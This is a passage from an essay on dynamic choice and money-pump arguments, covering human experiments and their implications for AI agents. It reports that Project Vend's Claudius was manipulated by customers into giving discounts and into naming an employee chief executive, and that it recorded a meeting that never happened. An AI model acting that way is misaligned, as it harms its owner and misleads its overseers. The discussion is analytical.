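| Naive | enters the draw, takes the £30 if she wins | takes the £30 if she wins | what a 20% chance of £50 is worth to her |
| Resolute | enters the draw, gambles if she wins | gambles if she wins | what a 20% chance of £50 is worth to her |
| Sophisticated | takes the fixed lottery | takes the £30 if she wins | what a 25% chance of £30 is worth to her |

Without the fixed lottery, the naive and sophisticated students make the same choice, but the naive student bids for a gamble she will not take.

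Two more trees presented the same lotteries as a single choice. Each tree had three versions, with prizes of up to £150, so every student made 12 bids and played 12 trees. Hey and Lotito fixed the random draws so that the students would reach the later choices, and they admit in a footnote that this was deception.

The students bid in groups of five. At the end, one of them drew a tree at random, and the group's highest bidder bought it at the second-highest bid and received whatever it had paid when she played it. In this kind of auction, nobody gains by bidding more or less than the tree is worth to them. But the stakes were modest, since a tree paid £8.83 on average and the four students in each group who didn't buy one kept their £20 participation fee.

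According to Hey and Lotito, people who face the same question twice change their answer roughly 25 to 35 percent of the time, so a single series of choices is weak evidence of someone's policy. They therefore fitted a statistical model to each student's 24 responses, once for each policy. The model allows for errors and for preferences that give probabilities more or less weight than expected utility theory does. They assigned each student to the policy that fitted best, classifying 25 as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated.

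Some of these assignments were close to arbitrary. Hey and Lotito give a formula that turns the fits into probabilities, assuming the three policies were equally likely initially. For one student they classify as naive, the formula gives a probability of 34 percent for naive choice and 33 percent for each of the other two.

### Dividing forty euros

In *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, Hey and Panaccione (2009) used a simpler task and added the myopic type. Their 71 subjects, most of them students in Rome, each faced 27 problems. In each problem, a subject divided €40 between Left and Right, and a random draw picked one side. The subject kept only the money on that side, divided it again in the same way, and kept whatever was on the side that a second draw picked. At the end, Hey and Panaccione paid each subject the result of one randomly chosen problem.

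The paper calculates what a moderately risk-averse person who violates expected utility theory would do under each policy. The table gives a problem in which Left has a 60 percent chance of winning the first draw and, if it wins, an 80 percent chance of winning the second.

| Policy | Puts on Left at first | Puts on Left again if Left wins | Share of the remaining money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | €20.00 | €13.80 | 69% |
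| Naive | €28.88 | €19.93 | 69% |
| Sophisticated | €24.69 | €17.04 | 69% |
| Resolute | €28.88 | €23.32 | 81% |

The naive and resolute types begin the same way because they have the same plan, but only the resolute type sticks to it after the first draw.

For each policy, Hey and Panaccione again fitted a model to each subject's choices. The resolute model fitted best for 39 subjects, more than half. The journal version, *Dynamic decision making* (Hey and Panaccione, 2011), also describes the majority as resolute. The table below compares the two experiments, with separate counts for subjects whose best-fitting model differed significantly from expected utility theory, at the 1 percent level in York and the 5 percent level in Rome.

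| Subjects | Naive | Resolute | Sophisticated | Myopic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hey and Lotito, all 50 | 25 | 20 | 5 | not tested |
| The 28 who clearly violate expected utility theory | 15 | 12 | 1 | not tested |
| Hey and Panaccione, all 71 | 9 | 39 | 16 | 7 |
| The 35 who clearly violate expected utility theory | 2 | 24 | 7 | 2 |

Here too, many subjects could not be classified with confidence, since for 35 of the 71 no model fitted significantly better than all the others at the 5 percent level. Of the other 36, 61 percent were classified as resolute. Hey and Panaccione also tested their method on simulated subjects. It always classified naive and resolute ones correctly, but it misclassified 30 percent of the myopic ones, 12 percent of them as resolute. These figures apply to one set of assumed preferences, and the method would do worse with preferences closer to expected utility theory.

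Both teams were surprised to find so many resolute subjects. Hey and Lotito suggest that the students used the 15 minutes they had for each set of trees to work out a strategy and saw that sticking to it was better. This can't be the whole explanation, since Hey and Panaccione required only a 45-second wait before the first choice and found an even larger share of resolute subjects.

### What a resolute choice can hide

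A person whose preferences satisfy expected utility theory can act like a resolute chooser without needing any resolve. Suppose she prefers an 80 percent chance of £50 to £30 for certain. By the independence axiom, she also prefers a 20 percent chance of £50 to a 25 percent chance of £30. If she prefers both of these gambles to the fixed lottery, she enters the draw and takes the 80 percent gamble if she wins, as a resolute student would. She prefers the gamble both before the draw and after winning it, so she has no temptation to resist.

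This is why the two teams looked separately at subjects who clearly violated expected utility theory. But the test for a violation depends on which policy is assumed. For one of Hey and Panaccione's subjects, the resolute model implies a clear violation, while the myopic model implies none. Here the resolute model fits far better, since the subject's choices are about 400 billion times as probable under it as under the next best model. When the fits are close, the same choices could come from a resolute person who violates the theory or from someone who satisfies it and follows another policy.

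A rule of thumb can also make the four policies impossible to tell apart. Someone who always divides her money in proportion to the chances, putting €24 of the €40 on a side with a 60 percent chance, makes the same choices under all of them.

Among people who do violate the theory, the experiments don't distinguish McClennen's agent, who may have to resist the £30, from Machina's, who still prefers to gamble after winning the draw. Both agents make the same choices, so the 39 resolute subjects in Rome may not have needed any willpower.

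Asking people about their plans would not easily solve this. Hey and Lotito point out that subjects have no incentive to report a plan honestly unless they must carry it out, and requiring them to do so would turn the task into one of committing in advance. Asking might also prompt people to plan when they otherwise would not.

In both experiments, subjects had to remember a plan for only one later choice, which came soon after the first. Someone who forgot the plan and decided afresh would have looked naive. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people could keep to "keep A" through thirty offers, or to a savings plan for thirty years. Hey and Panaccione would like to add more stages, but calculating what each type should do is difficult even with two.

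### Does a risk already survived affect the next choice?

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998) tested four principles of dynamic choice directly in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*. They used real payments to study the Allais pattern, in which people prefer a sure sum to a gamble but switch when the chances of both shrink by the same factor. They report that only one principle, "timing independence", was violated. It requires people to choose the same way whether the uncertainty resolves earlier or later, if the problem is otherwise the same.

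Timing independence is close to McClennen's condition that an agent make the same choices step by step as when choosing a whole plan at the outset. A resolute agent satisfies this condition but violates separability, so one would expect violations of timing independence from naive or sophisticated people.

Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer then designed a stricter test of separability, reported in *Are Bygones Bygones?* (2010). They recruited 377 people, mainly students, and gave each of them a single paid task, so that no other paid task could influence the choice. One group chose between £8 for certain and an 80 percent chance of £14. The others first had to pick squares on a screen, and left the task with nothing if they hit a losing one. Those who avoided the losing squares could then make the same choice.

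| What came before the choice | Chance of surviving | People who made the choice | Share who gambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 48 | 56% |
| Picking one square out of eight, six of them losing | 25% | 50 | 48% |
| Picking six squares out of eight, one of them losing | 25% | 46 | 52% |

Before picking any squares, participants who faced a prior risk were in effect comparing a 20 percent chance of £14 with a 25 percent chance of £8. If they had the Allais pattern and kept to the choice that looked best at the start, they should have gambled more often than participants who faced no prior risk. They gambled slightly less often, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

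The subjects did show the Allais pattern in unpaid questions. Only 54 percent preferred a 75 percent chance of £30 to £18 for certain, but 88 percent preferred a 15 percent chance of £30 to a 20 percent chance of £18. If everyone who switched in such questions had been resolute, the share who gambled after surviving a risk should have risen by a similar amount. If only a minority were resolute, the effect would have been smaller, and with about 50 choices in each group, the experiment could easily have missed it.

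Two effects may also have cancelled out. Some people may have gambled because of the risk they had borne, while others felt they should not push their luck. Cubitt and colleagues looked for signs of this in the subjects' explanations of their choices. Only 4 of the 144 people who made the choice mentioned anything that had happened earlier.

McClennen could reply that nothing in this task required people to make a plan. Machina cannot give this reply, because his account does not depend on a plan.

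Experiments with unknown odds have not settled which policy is most common. Georgalos (2016) had people choose investments. Among subjects whose choices were affected by not knowing the odds, most were sophisticated and few were naive or resolute. The most common type was naive in York, resolute in Rome and sophisticated in this experiment. The tasks and statistical methods differed, so none of these shares can be assumed to hold for people in general.

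Other designs address some classification problems. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, Caferra, Hey and colleagues put people who satisfy expected utility theory in a separate category and compare paid with unpaid sessions. *When Allais meets Ulysses* compares the same people's choices across problems that resolve uncertainty at different times, whereas Cubitt and colleagues compared different groups. It finds that the size of the probabilities affects whether people treat a multi-stage lottery as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall odds. A person may therefore break different principles in different problems.

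### Has anyone become a money pump?

Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, looked for evidence that people with cyclic preferences lose money. Their search found 107 articles, but none showed a person being repeatedly exploited because of such preferences. The search selected articles by keyword, whether or not they reported an attempt to pump anyone, so the result does not represent 107 failed attempts.

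There is better evidence on a related pattern called preference reversal. Suppose a woman would choose lottery ticket A over ticket B, but would sell A for as little as $3 and B for no less than $5. If these prices reflect her preferences, she prefers B to $4, $4 to A, and A to B, which is a cycle.

Arkes and colleagues explain how a trader could exploit her. She has $2 and pays $5 for B, which leaves her $3 in debt. She gladly swaps B for A. The trader then buys A back for $3, so she ends up with no ticket and no money.

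Of 1,036 articles that their search for preference reversals produced, only four tested whether people lost money in this way. Three of them found that reversals became much rarer once people had been through such trades:

- Cherry, Crocker and Shogren found that the rate of reversals fell from 33 percent to about half that after three rounds, and to below 5 percent after nine.
- Chu and Chu counted 55 reversals in a group with no limit on the number of exploitative trades, and only one after three trades.
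- Cherry and Shogren found that reversals disappeared in all but 2 of 54 people after three rounds.

In the fourth study, by Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien, reversals were rare to begin with and did not become rarer, but the average loss per reversal fell by 39 percent.

Losing money seems to matter for this learning, since the results are mixed when nobody exploits people's reversals. Several studies found that reversals declined with repetition or when the rewards were real, but Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found no decline over six rounds with real money. Arkes and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence that incoherent preferences cost people much, or that people would fail to learn to avoid such costs.

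Gustafsson's reply to resolute agents who change their preferences applies here too. He thinks the money-pump argument has succeeded if a person has to give up her cyclic preferences to stop losing money. His argument also requires only one avoidable payment, while Arkes and colleagues looked for repeated exploitation.

Some people in the experiments may have come to value the tickets differently, while others may have kept the same preferences and realised that they had been naming prices carelessly. The experiments don't show who did which. Gustafsson's reply fits the first group better, since the second may never have had cyclic preferences. It also doesn't apply to someone who keeps her preferences but refuses the next trade because she has resolved not to pay again.

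Arkes and colleagues could accept Gustafsson's reply without giving up their main claim, because they are asking how much harm incoherence does, while he is asking whether it is rational. If the woman with the lottery tickets loses $2 once, notices, and changes her mind about what the tickets are worth, her loss is small, as Arkes and colleagues would expect. She has also given up the preferences that Gustafsson considers irrational.

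## What the three policies imply for AI agents

The economists who ran these experiments couldn't see whether a subject had made a plan or still remembered it. The developers of an AI agent, by contrast, decide which records it receives before each choice, and they can read, erase or rewrite those records between choices.

Most of today's AI agents run on a language model, a program that produces text in response to text. Other software turns some of this text into actions, such as accepting an offer, and adds the results to what the model receives next. The model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. In a new session, the window contains only what the software puts in it. For long tasks, developers therefore often let the agent write notes to a file and read them later.

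### Three ways to build the agent

Suppose an agent with cyclic preferences faces the Standard Money Pump, where the exploiter offers C for A, then B for C, then A− for B. The software opens a new session for each offer and tells the model only what it holds and what it could have instead. However well the model can reason, it will choose myopically, because each session contains no information about the other offers. It accepts all three and ends up with A−, which is A with less money.

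If the software gives the model the whole series in advance, the model can use sophisticated choice, working out how it would respond to each later offer before it responds to the present one. The agent then stops at C in the Standard Money Pump, but it pays in the Upfront Money Pump, where the exploiter offers A−, B and C in turn for A. It also has to predict its own behaviour correctly, which may be difficult because language models usually choose their words partly at random and can answer the same question differently on two occasions. An agent that expects to refuse A− at the last offer, and then accepts it, ends up with A−, as a naive agent does.

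Developers could build a resolute agent by having the model write down a plan, such as "keep A", before the first offer, and then read and follow it at every later offer.

A resolute agent gives its stored plan enough weight to turn down something it would otherwise take. An agent that merely stores the plan might reach node 3 of the Upfront Money Pump with a complete transcript, including its plan to keep A, and still accept C because it prefers C.

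Developers can test whether an agent's plan influences its last choice in a way that would be impossible with people. They can stop the agent at node 3, change "keep A" to "get C" in its notes, leave everything else as it was, and run the last choice many times with each version. If the agent takes C equally often with both versions, the plan doesn't influence its choice.

The software could also enforce the plan by blocking any attempt to accept C. The agent would then keep A even if the model chose C every time. The owner may not care what the model chose, but it matters if someone removes the block later or if the plan covers choices that the software can't check.

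### Cycles in the choices of language models

These differences cost an agent money only if its preferences can form a cycle. Researchers look for these cycles by repeatedly asking a model to choose between pairs of options and counting how often it picks each option.

Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models choices between simple gambles, such as a 7/24 chance of $5.00 and an 8/24 chance of $4.75. They collected 60,000 choices from five sets of gambles, written in six formats, and checked the choices against two standards. The first requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it also picks A over C at least half the time. The second requires the choices to look like random draws from several rankings,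 each internally consistent.

The models did well, with only 11 of 600 statistical comparisons giving substantial evidence against one of the standards. All 11 came from versions that Meta had trained further for conversation or following instructions, and seven came from a single model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. Six of the 11 occurred when the gambles combined percentages with dollar signs, which suggests that the model was sensitive to wording that should make no difference. But the test is narrow. Song and colleagues restricted each answer to a single token (a word or part of a word), so the models could not reason first. The models are also several generations old.

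Tests with moral questions and judgments of quality have found more inconsistency. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each faced 12 sets of moral choices, which varied in severity and in the order of the options. The choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles in 36 of the 60 resulting sets of answers. In only 8 of those 36 did the model also pick the same side at least 90 percent of the time. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), GPT-4o produced a cycle 4.7 percent of the time when judging three answers to the same question, compared with 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5.

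Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether such cycles could be just noise. They gave seven models four tasks: judging which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. They calculated how much inconsistency one ranking plus random error could produce. The models were more inconsistent than that, even when the question's wording and the order of the options stayed the same.

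Their measure also counts inconsistencies that aren't cycles. It requires a model that picks A over B and B over C to pick A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. A model that makes the three choices 70, 70 and 60 percent of the time fails, although it ranks A, B and C in order. They also found cycles. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. The cycles over city sizes and half-lives are harder to interpret, since getting a fact wrong doesn't show a preference.

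Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model behaves as if it contained several consistent rankings and used one of them for each answer. If so, the agent's memory matters. The tenant's flats are ranked A, B, C on rent; B, C, A on light; and C, A, B on distance. If an agent picks one of these rankings at random for every offer in the Standard Money Pump, and A− comes just below A in each, it accepts any given offer with probability 2/3. It therefore completes the cycle and pays with probability (2/3)³, or about 30 percent.

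If the agent picks a ranking before the first offer, writes it down and uses it throughout, it never pays, as the table shows.

| Ranking it uses throughout | What it does | What it ends with |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | refuses C | A |
| B, C, A | accepts C and B, refuses A− | B |
| C, A, B | accepts C, refuses B | C |

This agent needs no willpower, because it never refuses anything it ranks higher at the time. It only needs to keep using the same ranking. The example may be too neat, since the number of rankings Chawla and colleagues inferred varied a lot. On the runaway-car dilemmas, one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B, but DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five. Chawla and colleagues also don't claim that the rankings exist as separate parts inside a model.

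### Offering models a series of trades

Few researchers have gone on to offer a model the trades in a money pump. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper showed that one can use language models' inconsistent preferences to construct money pumps, and their inconsistent probabilities to construct sets of bets that guarantee a loss.

No one seems to have run the same agent through a money pump both with and without a record of its plan. Song and colleagues gave their models no memory of earlier trials and list choices with a history as a topic for future work.

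Such a study would have to run each pump many times. Suppose an agent ranks A above B and B above C, without a cycle, but picks the option it likes less 40 percent of the time. It completes the Standard Money Pump with probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 14 percent. An agent with cyclic preferences and the same error rate does so with probability 0.6³, or about 22 percent. A single payment is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences. The results also may not hold in other settings, since *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that tests of rational choice in language models give different results for different prompts, models, versions and subjects.

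### The shop that brought back its discounts

An experiment with a real shop shows how an agent can abandon a plan. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI systems, had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the results. The agent, called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It had tools for keeping notes because its full history would have overflowed the context window.

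Customers talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes. One customer asked whether a 25 percent discount for Anthropic employees made sense when 99 percent of the customers were Anthropic employees. Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would abolish the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

The agent may have lost its plan when the conversation left its context window, or it may have had the plan in its notes and ignored it whenever a customer asked nicely, as a naive agent would. The published account does not settle which happened. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. That would fit the second explanation, because each new request would make a discount look attractive again. Telling the two apart would require showing the agent its plan just before the next request.

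In Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025), the developers gave Claudius newer models, better tools and a manager, another agent called Seymour Cash that had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, and Claudius gave away half as many items. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it, and it tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Customers therefore still got money out of the shop in other ways. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius, so its second opinion was not very independent.

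Anthropic thinks procedures helped more. The developers told Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them to a customer. Its prices went up, and its delivery estimates became longer and more realistic. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory, since they make the agent apply the lessons of past mistakes whether or not it remembers them. But the developers changed many other things in the same period, so it's unclear how much the procedures contributed.

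### Keeping to a plan over many steps

The best measurements of plan-keeping come from agents that fix software bugs. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 attempts by agents running on four models. The standard plan told the agent to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code and check the patch. Other versions left out, added or reordered steps. One version had no plan, and in another the software repeated the standard plan every five steps.

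Each attempt's score is the cube root of the product of three fractions. The first is the share of planned steps that the agent carried out, the second is the share that it began in the right order, and the third falls when the agent does things outside the plan. For example, one agent carried out all four planned steps but wrote its test before finding the relevant code, so only three were in order. If it did nothing outside the plan, its score is the cube root of 1 × 3/4 × 1, or about 0.91.

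All the agents fixed more bugs when they followed the standard plan, but they departed from it in different ways. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often skipped or reordered steps. On a harder set of problems, the agents' adherence to the plan was 13 percent lower on average.

The reminders are the most informative part about resolve. They reduced departures from the plan and led the agents to fix more bugs. The agents already had the plan in their instructions, so the reminders increased its influence without adding new information. Liu and colleagues suggest that a plan's influence may fade as the context window fills with error messages, code and earlier reasoning.

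These plans came from the developers, whereas McClennen's resolute agent follows a plan of its own. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) comes closer to his case, because its agents declared what kind of plan they would use before acting. Ordinary agents kept the declared structure in only 22 to 45 percent of attempts, and longer plans were kept less often. When the software enforced the structure, the success rate rose from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, and from 36 to 44 percent on a set of software bugs. As with blocking C in the money pump, these gains show that keeping the plan helps, but not that the model would keep it without enforcement.

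An agent can also fail to carry out a plan that it has no reason to abandon. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separates planning from execution and finds that executing many steps is difficult in itself. An agent comparing flights may have a good procedure and still make a mistake at the fortieth flight, whereas the naive agent in a money pump departs from its plan because it now prefers a different option.

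The result may be much the same for the person using the agent. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for any departure from the original task over a long run. Its remedy is to train a separate agent to watch the first and steer it back towards the goal.

### Does exploitation push AI towards expected utility?

Some people expect capable AI systems to behave as expected utility theory requires, partly because they think other systems could be exploited. A system that pays for what it could have had for free wastes resources it could have used for its goals. Its developers, its competitors or the system itself will have a reason to remove the preferences that cause the waste. If only preferences that satisfy expected utility theory are safe from such losses, systems should move closer to the theory as they become more capable.

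Some of the studies that Andrews summarises fit this prediction. Tak and colleagues (2026) found that language models often violate the axioms of expected utility theory, but that models that reason at greater length do considerably better. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms. Chandak and colleagues (2025) trained models to forecast events, which made their forecasts harder to exploit even though the training did not target consistency. This result comes closest to the process the argument describes, but it concerns probabilities rather than preferences. In the Llama tests, by contrast, the only violations came from models that had received further training.

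Andrews suggests training models directly for consistency. Suppose a model gives a 60 percent probability to rain tomorrow and also 60 percent to no rain. By its own probabilities, 60 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a bet that pays $1 if it doesn't. If it bought both, it would pay $1.20 and get back $1. The sure loss is 20 cents on two $1 bets, or 10 cents per dollar staked, and training could penalise the model by that amount. He warns that a perfectly consistent model could still have terrible goals.

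In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley attacks the theoretical part of the argument. Supporters often appeal to the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage, which show that one can describe an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy certain axioms. Thornley points out that these theorems are not about exploitation. Connecting the axioms with losses requires money-pump arguments, and Gustafsson's versions depend on separability.

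Thornley also describes a policy for agents that cannot rank all their options. Under this policy, an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The policy would protect Kay, who could not rank a beach holiday against a painting course, from being money-pumped. After she has turned down seven days at the beach, she cannot choose six, so she takes the course. The policy never requires her to choose against her preferences, but she has to remember what she turned down.

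Thornley did not design the policy for cyclic preferences, but applying it to them in the Upfront Money Pump gives a surprising result.

| Node | Offer | Already turned down | What the policy rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | nothing | nothing |
| 2 | B | A− | B, because the agent prefers A− |
| 3 | C | A− and B | C, because the agent prefers B |

If the agent refuses A−, it will therefore keep A to the end. An agent that foresees this refuses A− and pays nothing. But at node 3 it turns down C although it prefers C to A, so Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice applies to it as well. The policy can also rule out every option an agent has. If the persistent exploiter's victim accepts C and then refuses B, the exploiter offers B again. The policy now rules out B because the agent gave up A, and C because the agent turned down B.

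One reply to Thornley is that behaviour matters more than what goes on inside the agent. If Kay always acts consistently with her past choices, an observer might describe her as someone with a complete ranking who made up her mind on the first day. On this view, exploitation could still push AI systems to act as expected utility theory requires, whatever their preferences are like. *On Money-Pump Arguments* points out that some proposals for AI that can safely be shut down rely on agents with incomplete preferences. Such a proposal could fail if the agent started acting as though it had a complete ranking.

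The philosopher Adam Bales has also argued that the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails. One problem is that money-pump arguments were meant to judge preferences, not to predict which preferences an AI system will have. For that purpose, Gustafsson assumes that the agent knows the whole series of offers. A real AI system often won't know which offers are coming, and then even the Standard Money Pump can work against it. This makes the pressure to avoid cyclic preferences stronger than the philosophical argument alone suggests. On the other hand, a system that is good at forecasting might anticipate and avoid most exploiters. If it rarely lost anything, giving up preferences it cared about could be worse for it than an occasional loss.

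*On Money-Pump Arguments* adds that it can be unclear whether an agent has lost anything. Someone who pays to travel from city to city and ends up where she started may have wanted the journey. Similarly, Claudius's discounts in Project Vend cost the shop money, but if its choices aimed at pleasing customers, Claudius may have lost nothing that mattered to it.

### Updateless agents

*On Money-Pump Arguments* also claims that separability is false, based on an idea called updatelessness. Under most theories, an agent takes account of what it has learned and then chooses the best act. An updateless agent instead follows the policy that looked best before it had observed anything, where a policy specifies an act for everything the agent might observe. Suppose a very reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would hand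 over $100 on tails. On tails, it asks for the $100. The coin lands tails. An agent that looks only ahead keeps its money, since it can no longer gain anything by paying. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss the policy of paying was worth about ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

McClennen's resolute agent also acts on a plan that looked best earlier, but only if it actually adopted that plan. If it hears about the game only after the coin has landed, it has no plan to keep and no reason to pay. The updateless agent pays anyway, because it follows the plan it would have made. It needs no record of a past decision, but it does need its original probabilities and a description of the possibilities that the coin ruled out. McClennen also requires that both the earlier and the later self gain from cooperating, which the updateless theory does not. On tails, the later self just loses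 $100.

This refutes separability only if it is rational to pay on tails. Michael Bratman's answer to Gauthier would apply here too: it was good to be the kind of agent that pays, but that is no reason to pay once the coin has landed tails. Anyone convinced by this will keep separability and accept that some rational agents do worse in this game.

An updateless agent can also still rank its policies by expected utility, as in the calculation above. This ranking satisfies the independence axiom, although the agent's single choices may look odd to someone who considers only what lies ahead. An updateless agent with cyclic preferences over A, B and C still needs a rule for choosing which outcome to aim for.

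### When a plan should give way

A plan that protects an agent from an exploiter can also make it ignore good advice. Claudius kept selling Coke Zero for $3 after a customer told it that nobody would pay that next to a fridge where employees could get one for free. Liu and colleagues found that coding agents did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. An agent that always keeps its plans will do badly whenever the plan is bad, and its users will find it hard to correct.

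In the second phase of Project Vend, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The AI agents Claudius and Cash were ready to go ahead. Cash cancelled the deal after another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. This was the right decision, and a very stubborn agent would not have made it.

The decision theorists discussed earlier suggest three conditions for reopening a plan. For McClennen, a plan can stop binding the agent when something unexpected happens. Bradley and Stefánsson would let an agent drop a plan when it learns something that removes the reason for the plan. In Jaffray's procedure, a later self may refuse to follow the plan when the sacrifice exceeds a fixed limit. None of them was writing about AI agents, but their conditions can apply to the cases above.

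| Condition | The onion contract is illegal | A customer asks for a discount | The exploiter offers C at node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something unexpected has happened | reopen | keep | keep |
| The reason for the plan has gone | reopen | keep | disputed |
| The sacrifice exceeds the limit | reopen if the penalty is high enough | keep unless refusing costs too much | depends on how much better C is |

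The first condition gives the most sensible answers. The agent knew from the start that customers would ask for discounts and that the exploiter would offer C, so neither event is a reason to reconsider. Under the second condition, the answer depends on whether the agent still has a reason to keep A at node 3, which Bratman and Gauthier dispute. Under the third, an exploiter can succeed by making his offer attractive enough.

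None of these conditions depends on who wants the change. This matters for an AI agent because a correction from its owner and a trick by an exploiter may both reach it as a few lines of text. Developers could write an exception for the owner into the plan, such as "keep A unless the owner tells you to stop". The agent would then be following its plan when it accepted the owner's correction, and it could still refuse everyone else.

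This works only if the agent can tell who the owner is. During a vote on a name for the manager, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius eventually announced that Mihir was the actual chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to step in. An exploiter who can pass himself off as the owner doesn't need a money pump. Having the software verify who is giving an instruction would be safer than leaving this to the model's judgment.

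The agent's own notes also need checking. Claudius once recorded a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, and a resolute agent with a similar error in its notes could follow a plan it never made.
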